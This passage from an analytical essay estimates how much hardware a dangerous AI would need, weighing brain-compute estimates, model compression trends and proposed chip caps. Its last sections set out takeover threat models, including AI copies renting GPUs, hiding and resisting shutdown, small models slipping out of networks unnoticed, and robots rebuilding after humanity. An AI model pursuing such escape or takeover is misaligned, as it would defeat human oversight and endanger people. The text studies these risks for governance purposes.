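The card has only 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB would not fit on it. Even if it fit, the card could read it only 10 times a second. Byrnes kept the 75% anyway, saying the original estimate had left room for errors of this size.

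Whether the card is still enough depends on how much knowledge a mind uses at any moment. Byrnes suggests that most of what people know is dormant most of the time, because they often fail to recall something until someone gives them a hint. A PC could keep the dormant part in its ordinary memory, which can be much larger than the card's but is only about a tenth as fast. At 100 GB per second, it could supply 30 GB in 0.3 seconds, which is roughly how long Byrnes assumes a thought lasts. One 2023 gaming PC could therefore still be enough if knowledge is mostly dormant, though with less room for error. If a mind has to search everything it knows many times a second, the gaming PC would not be enough, but a 512 GB Mac Studio would still have five times the necessary memory. That machine is expensive, but it would be no easier to find than a gaming PC.

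Byrnes's second correction may matter more. A mind that keeps learning needs more memory than its current knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. Byrnes thinks real AGI must keep learning while it runs, so this extra memory can't be thrown away after training. He answers that fewer than 1% of the brain's operations involve these unlikely ideas, and that a much smaller store could serve the rest. That might be right, but it is a guess about how a machine that nobody has designed would work.

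### Cannell's objection

Cannell accepts that about 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second but thinks a computer would need 100 to 1,000 of the cards to match them. Part of the reason is that a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no connection, so a programmer who puts such a network on a graphics card has to fill the gaps with zeros, and multiplying by zero takes the card as long as multiplying by any other number. Cannell estimates that the filled-in network would have 10^15 synapses, most of them zeros, updated 100 times a second, which comes to 10^17 FLOP/s.

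The cards also have to fetch numbers from memory before they can multiply them. When they run a single mind with one train of thought, they use each number only about once per fetch. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second require fetching 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes per second, so the job would take 100 cards however fast they calculate.

Cannell isn't satisfied by Byrnes's answer that the brain holds a small amount of knowledge, because using less memory often requires more computation. A heavily compressed archive takes up little space, but a computer may have to unpack all of it to find one fact. A larger archive with a good index lets the computer look up the fact directly. Cannell thinks the brain has so many synapses because the extra memory saves computation, and that compressing its contents into 10 GB would greatly increase the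 computation needed to use them.

The table converts the estimates into numbers of RTX 4090s, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each. It counts only arithmetic, not memory. Cannell has given two figures, and the lower one is in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Number of RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^13 to 10^14 | About 1 |
| Carlsmith, as Byrnes reports the range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1 to 1,200 |
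| Cannell | 10^16 to 10^17 | 120 to 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |

Cannell also estimates the brain's storage capacity at about 10 TB, which would fill more than 400 of the cards, or half the memory of one data-center rack.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used all those synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. Byrnes estimated that it gets less. Running GPT-3 forward and backward once takes about 3 × 10^11 operations. If a tenth of the cortex does comparable work, that tenth uses about 3 × 10^12 operations in 0.3 seconds, ten times as many. Cannell recalculated the GPT-3 figure as 8 × 10^11 and argued that the two are equal within the uncertainty. Cannell added that the brain learned from far less text, as one would expect of a much larger network trained on less data.

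Cannell and Byrnes can't settle this with GPT-3 because they disagree about what it lacks. Cannell compares GPT-3 to the brain's language areas and says that making it bigger would no more produce AGI than enlarging those areas would. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage over AI is that they can figure out tasks they don't yet know how to do. He thinks this ability comes from how people learn, and that more stored information wouldn't provide it.

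Language models allow a rough check on Cannell's point about fetching numbers from memory. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) puts human thought at about 10 tokens per second. At that speed, a card that reads 1,000 GB per second can read 100 GB for each token, enough for about 170 billion active parameters at 4.8 bits each. An RTX 4090 can't hold nearly that many, so its memory capacity limits such a model long before its reading speed does. The fetching problem mostly goes away if a compact model can have human-level abilities, but one card is far from enough if those abilities need something as large and sparse as a brain.

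Even by Cannell's figures, running the AI wouldn't take a large data center. One hundred RTX 4090s draw about 45 kilowatts, and a hundred of today's top gaming cards would cost about $660,000. A startup or a university department could manage that. A thousand cards would be much harder to hide. Cannell also expects that training AGI will take about as much computing as GPT-4 did, which would require a data center.

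The number of GPUs each mind needs also affects whether an AI could manage without people. An AI that got rid of humanity would need robots to keep the power on and eventually to make new chips. If controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs, the AI could hardly start with the computers that already exist. But if one gaming GPU were enough, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level minds, according to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

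### If language models are the wrong method

Byrnes's 75% estimate applies to a method that nobody has found yet. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, however much people improve them, and that a different method will reach it with surprisingly little computing power.

The main evidence is again the brain. Byrnes describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that enormous amounts of computing and engineering make up for its absence in language models. Byrnes proposes testing whether an AI can write a business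 plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

Byrnes thinks that about one consumer gaming card would be enough even to train such an AI from scratch. A human brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn's to a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of engineering work. The AI analyst Holden Karnofsky has suggested that training a language model might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap beyond saying that different algorithms are different. But if a new method had a ratio like the brain's, training an AI would take little more hardware than running it.

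Byrnes expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the new method would need less than about 2 × 10^22. That is in the same range as the 6 × 10^22 operations that a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs in 20 years. Training on one gaming card might take many months. Byrnes thinks researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-center GPU, and finish in a couple of weeks. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, ten H100s would perform 2 × 10^22 operations in 23 days.

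Cannell doubts that such a method exists. Evolution tried out brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, and AI researchers have since arrived at them too. Cannell also uses video games as evidence, but for the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. Whenever a more powerful machine came out, programmers needed only a few years to find out what it could do, and even the best programmer couldn't get a modern game engine to run on an old Atari. If software usually catches up with hardware that fast, someone would probably have found a method thousands of times better than today's already.

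In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answers the objection that if the core of intelligence were simple, someone would have found it already. Part of his answer is a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody has proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. The proof could still be simple, since many proofs look elegant once someone has found them. The core of intelligence might likewise be simple and hard to find.

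Language models have since helped solve that problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026, but improved a long-standing result on a related question. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model solved another of the million-dollar problems, on the equations that describe how fluids move. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude.

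The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

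This is a serious problem for Byrnes's view of language models. *Foom & Doom 1* says that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what humans already know. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years goes well beyond that limit.

Byrnes could still point out that Alpöge chose the problem and the starting idea, and that mathematics suits these models unusually well. A model can use a proof checker to find out exactly whether it has succeeded, so it can practice millions of times. A company founder has no such check and may have to wait years to learn whether a decision was right. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence about the billion-dollar company than about mathematics.

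So far, the Riemann hypothesis has not been a good example of a hard problem with a simple answer. A shorter version of the proof followed within five days, but Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of its steps unproved. Mathematicians may still find a much simpler proof.

If language models can become dangerous by themselves, the brain is no longer direct evidence of how much hardware the first dangerous AI will need. Byrnes lists ways the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, and the first is roughly that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found it years later. That seems to describe what may be happening now. The hardware requirement would then depend on how far people can shrink language models, and the brain would show only that far smaller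 systems are possible.

But good language models could also help someone find the more efficient method. One helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it hard to believe Byrnes's 2025 prediction that they would remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. If the method really ran on a few graphics cards, experiments would also need little hardware, so an AI could try a great many ideas. The recent progress therefore suggests that Byrnes was wrong about language models, but it also makes it more likely that someone will soon find a method like the one Byrnes describes, if it exists. In 2025 Byrnes expected this to take 5 to 25 years.

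### Caps on unmonitored chips

If Yudkowsky is right about the 1995 home computer, no practical limit on hardware could rule out AGI forever. The limits that he and like-minded people propose are far above a gaming PC. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

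These caps would do little to stop anyone from running a dangerous model whose weights were already available. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the 493 GB version of Muse Spark Open. The caps are mainly meant to stop people from developing more capable AI, and the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. The caps make sense for that purpose, because sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone who stayed under the cap could not easily train a large language model in secret.

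The proposed limits on hardware and training would not stop someone from using Byrnes's method. A training run of 2 × 10^22 operations is 50 times smaller than the treaty's limit. The ten H100s Byrnes has in mind would exceed the book's hardware limit but not the treaty's, and a patient researcher with one gaming card would be under both. The book and the treaty also call for restrictions on research into more powerful AI methods, and in Byrnes's scenario prevention would have to depend mostly on those. Byrnes considers it a waste of time even to discuss regulating people who play with small models and publish what they find.

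*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* would restrict desktop computers to well below a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, because thousands of small machines could work together. Any legal limit would have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the level people believed to be safe. The world would also have to stop making powerful chips and get rid of existing ones, which the post concedes might just create a black market.

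Byrnes expects that once people know the new method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data center is and what it is running. Even if training turns out to need a data center, Byrnes expects the finished weights to eventually reach the dark web, where anyone with a good enough PC could download them.

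## The case that the requirement starts high and falls

The first dangerous AI might need a data center, but a few years later an equally capable one might run on home computers. In that case H(t), the smallest hardware that can run a dangerous model, starts well above D(t), the most that dispersed hardware can handle, and later drops below it. Until that drop, the need for concentrated hardware would give people some time to find a rogue AI and switch it off, and to prepare for when they no longer can.

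Developers already fit the same abilities onto smaller machines every year, so this view doesn't depend on an undiscovered method like the one Byrnes expects. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), anything that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That forecast is based on test scores, and the machine needed for a dangerous ability might shrink more slowly than the machine needed for a given test score, or stop shrinking at some size.

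### How the same ability fits into less memory

One way to lower the hardware requirement is to train a small model for longer. For a fixed amount of training computation, a fairly large model trained on a moderate amount of text usually predicts best. A developer who cares more about running costs can train a smaller model on far more text. This wastes some computation during training but saves memory on every machine that later runs the model.

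Distillation gives the small model better material to learn from. The developer has a strong model answer many questions and write out its reasoning, throws away the wrong answers, and trains the small model to predict the rest. In data collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, that scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

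Quantization also reduces the memory a model needs. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts it to a quarter. Going from 4 to 2 would halve it again, usually with a noticeable loss of quality, and almost no further reduction is possible after that. The figure of 5 TB for a 10-trillion-parameter model is already based on 4 bits per parameter.

Sparser models, which have few active parameters, reduce arithmetic and cost but not memory. They perform better than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters but worse than ordinary models with the same total number. Sparsity can therefore lower the cost of a given ability while raising its memory requirement.

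Better chips raise D(t) but don't change H(t). So far they have helped only a little. NVIDIA's top gaming card went from 24 GB of memory in the RTX 4090 to 32 GB in the RTX 5090, released more than two years later. Software therefore has to close most of the gap between H(t) and D(t).

### How far a gaming card lags behind the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best model that fits on one gaming card trails the best model overall. The researchers calculated that, at 4 bits and while processing 8,000 tokens, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of up to about 40 billion. They drew one trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits and another through the scores of frontier models, and measured the average time gap between the lines.

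Small models lagged the frontier by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, including those two. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the lag was 12.4 months. The gap there was closing because the small models' rating rose by about 125 points a year and the frontier's by about 80.

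The real lag may be longer because of the benchmark tuning mentioned earlier. *How far behind are open models?* roughly estimates the effect for open-weight models in general. Across 17 benchmarks, these models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Adding that four-month difference to Epoch AI's three test-based figures gives 10 to 11 months. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, allows another 6 to 12 months between matching a frontier model on benchmarks and matching it in real use.

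Models that reason at length also need more working memory, because they may write 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 16 GB for an answer that long, instead of 7, which would cut the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But Epoch AI assumed a rather wasteful design, and the 30-billion-parameter model described earlier stores about an eighth as much per token.

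Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, and the leading models are much too large for a gaming card. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

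It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap peaking at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then narrowing to between 2 and 3.5 months, but *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around January 2025. The first uses a single index and the second uses many separate tests, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 660 GB at 4.8 bits each. HP's 748 GB workstation could hold it, with 88 GB left for the text. An office machine can therefore run a model that matches the score on Raschka's chosen index of Claude Fable 5, the best public model in June 2026. If Li's central estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 is right, the size needed for that score fell by a factor of three in six months, a rate of about ten a year. But Li's range starts at 1.1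 trillion, and if that figure is right, the size needed didn't fall at all.

### Training cost, price and size

Estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Alibaba released the first version of Qwen3 30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model is more capable and took about a tenth of the computation to train. Its size fell much less, from 72 billion parameters to 30 billion, a factor of 2.4. It costs more to run because the price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens per answer.

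For training, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in December 2025, that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where b rises as methods improve. As Epoch AI explains, the aim is to separate the gains that come from more computing from those that come from better software. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in training computation but used similar methods. They had only 12, all from Meta's Llama family, and the result depends heavily on them.

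A simpler way to estimate how fast others can catch up is to find the least training computation anyone has needed so far to reach each level of capability, then track how quickly that minimum falls. An analysis posted on LessWrong did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the minimum fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a year, depending on how it averaged the levels. Its final estimate was a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

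The argument for such a high number is that followers have an easier job than pioneers, because they know the ability is possible and can train on the leading models' outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, which makes sense for studying progress at the frontier but not for studying how a dangerous ability spreads. One critic replied that the method is unreliable because its estimates for individual capability levels ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and many do better only because they reason for longer when they run. The critic still thought a factor of 3 was too low for catching up.

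Cheaper training does not necessarily mean that a model needs less memory, because a developer can spend the savings on a larger model.

For the price of running a model, the best evidence comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark, so that a model with cheap tokens but long answers gained no unfair advantage. They then fitted the equation

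log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

in which β₂ gives the change in price over time at a constant score. For models that offered the best score at their price, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Some of the fall in price came from competition and cheaper hardware. Among open-weight models, which many companies can offer at low margins, prices fell by a factor of about 3 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The fall also varied with the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. The factor of 3 is still a fall in price, so it includes the savings from sparser models, which don't reduce the memory needed.

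Only the number of parameters directly affects how much memory a model needs. In the research mentioned earlier, ability per parameter on reasoning tests doubled every three and a half months, which implies about an 11-fold increase a year. Epoch AI's data include an even faster case. In May 2025, a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored within a point of the January one with 33 billion on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index. The size fell to about a quarter in four months, although one hand-picked pair is weak evidence.

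| Quantity for a fixed capability | Factor per year | What it does to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, Ho and colleagues | About 6 | Nothing directly |
| Training computation, catching up | 16 to 60 | Nothing directly |
| Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 | Reduces it only in part |
| Price, from better algorithms alone | About 3 | Reduces it only in part |
| Parameters for a given reasoning score | About 11 | Reduces it by the same factor |
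| Parameters for recalling rare facts, from Li | About 1 | Leaves it unchanged |

### From 5 terabytes to 32 gigabytes

Suppose the first dangerous model has 10 trillion parameters and takes 5 TB at 4 bits each. To fit on a 32 GB gaming card, it has to shrink by a factor of 5,000 ÷ 32, or about 156. If the memory needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor r each year, this takes

years = log(156) ÷ log(r)

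which is 2.2 years at a factor of 10 a year and 4.6 years at a factor of 3. The faster rate is close to the one for reasoning tests. The slower rate allows for abilities that depend partly on knowledge, and happens to be a little below the Qwen pair's, which works out at about 4 a year.

A gaming card is not the only kind of dispersed hardware, and larger machines come within reach much sooner.

| Machine | Shrinking needed from 5 TB | Years at 10× a year | Years at 3× a year |
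|---|---|---|---|
| Top workstation, 748 GB | 6.7× | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Large-memory workstation, 512 GB | 9.8× | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Small AI desktop, 64 GB | 78× | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | 156× | 2.2 | 4.6 |

These times assume that the model's parameters fill the card's memory, leaving none for working memory. If we leave room for it, a 32 GB card can hold about 40 billion parameters, so the factor becomes 250 and the wait 2.4 or 5.0 years.

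All of these times for a gaming card are longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured, partly because many frontier models of 2024 and 2025 probably had far fewer than 10 trillion parameters. Another reason is that the first reductions in parameter count are the easiest when the original model is as oversized as GPT-4 was. Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena about a year later with roughly 1/67 of the parameters, but another 67-fold reduction in the following year is not guaranteed.

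The time needed also depends on the starting size. If the first dangerous model needed 144 TB, like the largest models Nesov expects in 2028, it would have to shrink by a factor of 4,500 to fit on the card. That would take 3.7 years at the faster rate and 7.7 at the slower one.

The wait also starts when the model first exists, which may be well before anyone outside the company hears of it. If a developer kept the model private for six months, more than half of the shortest wait in the table would pass before outsiders knew about the model.

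### What could stop the fall

A limit on knowledge per parameter would be the firmest obstacle to lowering the requirement. At 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, the low end of the range in Li's work, a 40-billion-parameter model can store about 10 GB of facts and a 10-trillion-parameter model 2.5 TB. Better training may help a developer choose which facts the smaller model keeps, but that model must still omit most of what the larger one can store.

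The DeepSeek and Tencent models that did well on reasoning show signs of this. Epoch AI lists a 4-billion-parameter Tencent model from August 2025 that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MMLU-Pro, however, it scored 52%, compared with the DeepSeek model's 74%. Still, a rogue AI could look up some of what it lacked, and Byrnes's guess that a person's knowledge takes up 10 to 100 GB suggests that the limit may be low.

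Long tasks may be harder to shrink than exam questions. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple reason. If a task has n steps, each fails independently with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task, then the longest task a model completes with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

steps. A model with an error rate of 1% per step can do about 69 steps with a 50% chance of success, and one with an error rate of 0.1% can do about 693. On a ten-step test, the two score 90% and 99%, which looks like a small difference. On a 500-step project, they succeed 0.7% and 61% of the time.

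Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so the formula probably exaggerates the difference. Open-weight models do not seem to fall much further behind on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But the open models behind these figures are mostly the largest ones, so the figures do not show that a model on a gaming card can keep up.

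Small models also depend on stronger ones to learn from. Developers of the stronger models can hide their models' reasoning or block customers who seem to be copying them, and may have training material that nobody else can get. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes one area where closed labs could pull ahead, possibly by continually training their models on user feedback.

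This is a good reason to expect new abilities to appear first in large models, but a weaker reason to expect them to remain limited to them, because a dangerous model whose weights had leaked could be the teacher for a smaller one. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its output would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed assumed earlier for a gaming card, that would take 22 days, though it would need a machine with more memory than the card has. A billion tokens might not be enough to pass on a difficult ability, but this training takes so little compute that a rogue AI could use many more.

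High memory prices slow the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability, but don't stop it. A 512 GB Mac Studio costs 2.3 times as much as the previous model did in March 2025. If the memory needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, the original budget will be enough again after about four and a half months. If it falls by a factor of 3, that will take a little over nine months. A shortage that kept getting worse for years would matter more, though mainly for people who had not yet bought a machine.

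### New abilities at the top, old ones everywhere

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why an ability can spread to everyone while the leading developers stay ahead. In the paper's model, an AI's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training a program to recognize images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let any given budget buy better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect.

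Suppose training the first dangerous model costs $1 billion and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 3 a year. A company with $10 million could match it after 4.2 years, and a person with $10,000 after 10.5 years. If the cost fell by a factor of 10 a year, they could match it after 2 and 5 years. Meanwhile the original developer, still spending $1 billion, would have built a much more capable model. The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern among today's open models, which are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new tasks possible.

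Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous abilities will first appear in models from the biggest spenders, so overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks for a time. They note that specialized models can be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and a similarly specialized biology model might be dangerous without being large. The paper's waiting times apply only to people who train their own models, not to those who obtain published or stolen weights.

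The leading developers could use their better models for defense, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models in other hands can exploit them. Even when their models stop improving, they can run more copies. In biology this may not help enough, because a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a disease that a weaker one designed. It is uncertain how well defenders would use their lead.

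Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead itself will eventually shrink. They compare a developer whose spending grows by a factor of 3.57 a year with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each model forever. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. Their measure is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

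loss = 1,070 × (training computation)^−0.155 + 1.7

The exponent is small, so each further reduction in loss takes far more computation than the last. If $1,000 buys 10^20 operations at the start, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the big developer is spending about $340 million per model, and to 0.03 after fifteen, when it is spending nearly $200 billion. The timing is uncertain, since with an exponent from older research the gap peaks only after about ten years.

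Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period when the gap is large a possible "governance window", in which regulators have only a few developers to deal with. They expect the gap to close even faster for people who only want to run a model on a fixed budget. But they calculate this by treating a ninefold yearly fall in price as a ninefold rise in the effective size of model a person can afford, which again confuses price with memory. When they compared small models with the best ones by number of parameters, the evidence was inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

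They also doubt that the argument holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can learn things that no human text contains. Today's strongest models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability, since only a small share of text requires a skill such as arithmetic.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the three, now writing with Fogelson and Brown, narrowed the claim. They proved that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the bigger spender stays ahead forever. The same two models can therefore tie on one measure and differ on another. In chess, for example, a cheap phone now beats every human, so a larger computer can't have a higher win rate against people, but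 it can still beat the phone.

Whether H(t) falls therefore depends on whether the danger threshold is more like beating a human or beating the best computer. Fogelson and colleagues think the first comparison fits some dangers, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do that, a better model elsewhere doesn't make it harmless, and limits on computing power only delay its spread. Other dangers depend on how fast an attacker moves and how well it adapts to active defenders. If a takeover required winning such contests, the threshold would rise as the defenders' models improved, and a small model that was dangerous one year might be too weak the next.

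## How much capability is dangerous

H(t) depends on how capable an AI has to be before it is dangerous, so people who agree about every parameter count and price can still disagree about H(t). Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters differed more than a thousandfold in their estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI, partly because they had different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes thinks an AI could meet the forecasters' definition and still be a scientific advance away from directly threatening humanity's survival.

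Four levels of ability are often proposed as the threshold for dangerous capability. An AI might be able to survive and copy itself without human help, cause mass casualties, do AI research well enough to improve itself, or outplan and overpower human institutions. These are only roughly in order of difficulty, since a model that could talk someone through making a weapon might be very bad at renting a server.

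A catastrophe kills a great many people or does enormous damage, while a takeover leaves AI systems in lasting control, and either could happen without the other.

### Surviving and copying itself

Researchers use the term autonomous replication and adaptation for an AI's ability to acquire computers, install its weights on them, start new copies and work around whatever people do to stop it. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warns that the world is approaching a point of no return. If a graphics processor rents for $1 an hour and a copy can reliably earn more than that, each copy can pay for another, and their number grows exponentially until they run short of customers or chips. Copies that hide well or resist shutdown last longer, so selection would favor those traits even if nobody trained the model to have them. Segerie doesn't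 expect the first such AIs to kill everyone, but gives a 60% chance that fully adaptable ones would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of control.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats replication as an existential risk in itself, because shutting down servers no longer stops an AI that can reliably move to others.

Richard Ngo finds this unconvincing for any AI short of superintelligence. He argues that a rogue AI would live on the fringes of society and spend much of its effort evading the people trying to stop it. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less computing power. Ngo points out that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power. Researchers originally proposed replication as an easily measured benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and Ngo thinks many have since mistaken it for a danger in its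 own right.

Another commenter doubts that the copies could make a profit, because companies will run similar agents legally and competition will push the price of their work down to the cost of the computing. An AI that steals its computing could still profit because it doesn't pay that cost.

Ngo seems right that replication isn't enough for an AI to take over, since computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without doing so. But people can't simply switch off an AI that copies itself, and hardware limits are reassuring only if they can. Replication may not even be necessary to avoid shutdown, since *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether an AI operating on its own has to be able to copy itself before people lose control of it.

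If this is the threshold, small models have a large advantage. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security expert named O'Reilly argues that today's big models would almost certainly get caught, because sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine is easy to notice. At one gigabit per second, 100 GB takes about 13 minutes. The 15 GB of a 30-billion-parameter model takes two minutes, while the 6 TB of a 10-trillion-parameter model takes more than 13 hours and needs something like a rack of hardware at the receiving end. H(t) would then be the hardware needed to run the smallest model that can do the job, which could be a single gaming card.

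### Causing mass casualties

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that developers should have to adopt costly safeguards if their models have certain abilities. One is the ability to match a human expert at advising someone with a college education, but no relevant experience, on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have this expertise, and fewer still would want to use it that way. A model that gave anyone the expertise would remove the first limit. Karnofsky thinks the damage could run to trillions of dollars, as it did with COVID-19.

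The case is weaker for cyberattacks. The 2017 NotPetya attack did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky thinks that if attacks like it became far more common, they could cost tens of billions of dollars a year, at least until defenders caught up.

None of this amounts to a takeover. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but humans stayed in control. A much worse pandemic might bring governments down, but an AI would gain little from that without robots to keep its hardware running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes imagines an AI with one server, one solar cell and one remote-controlled robot on an otherwise empty Earth. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and the four build another four. This scenario works only if each robot's mind runs on modest hardware.

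An AI could also kill some people to frighten the rest into obeying. It would then have to survive their response, which takes more than knowing how to make a weapon.

This threshold probably needs the least hardware of the four, because an adviser is a single copy that answers at reading speed, while the human does the physical work and supplies the laboratory. Anyone who mainly fears a pandemic therefore has good reason to worry about single machines, even if the AI never goes rogue and simply does what a murderous owner asks. The risk also depends on factors other than AI, such as how easily a stranger can order synthetic DNA.

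### Doing AI research

Karnofsky's threshold for dangerous capability in AI research is a model that can do everything a top AI company's main research teams do, at similar cost, or one that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. Those teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each in late 2024, and Karnofsky estimates that copies of such a model could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of people.

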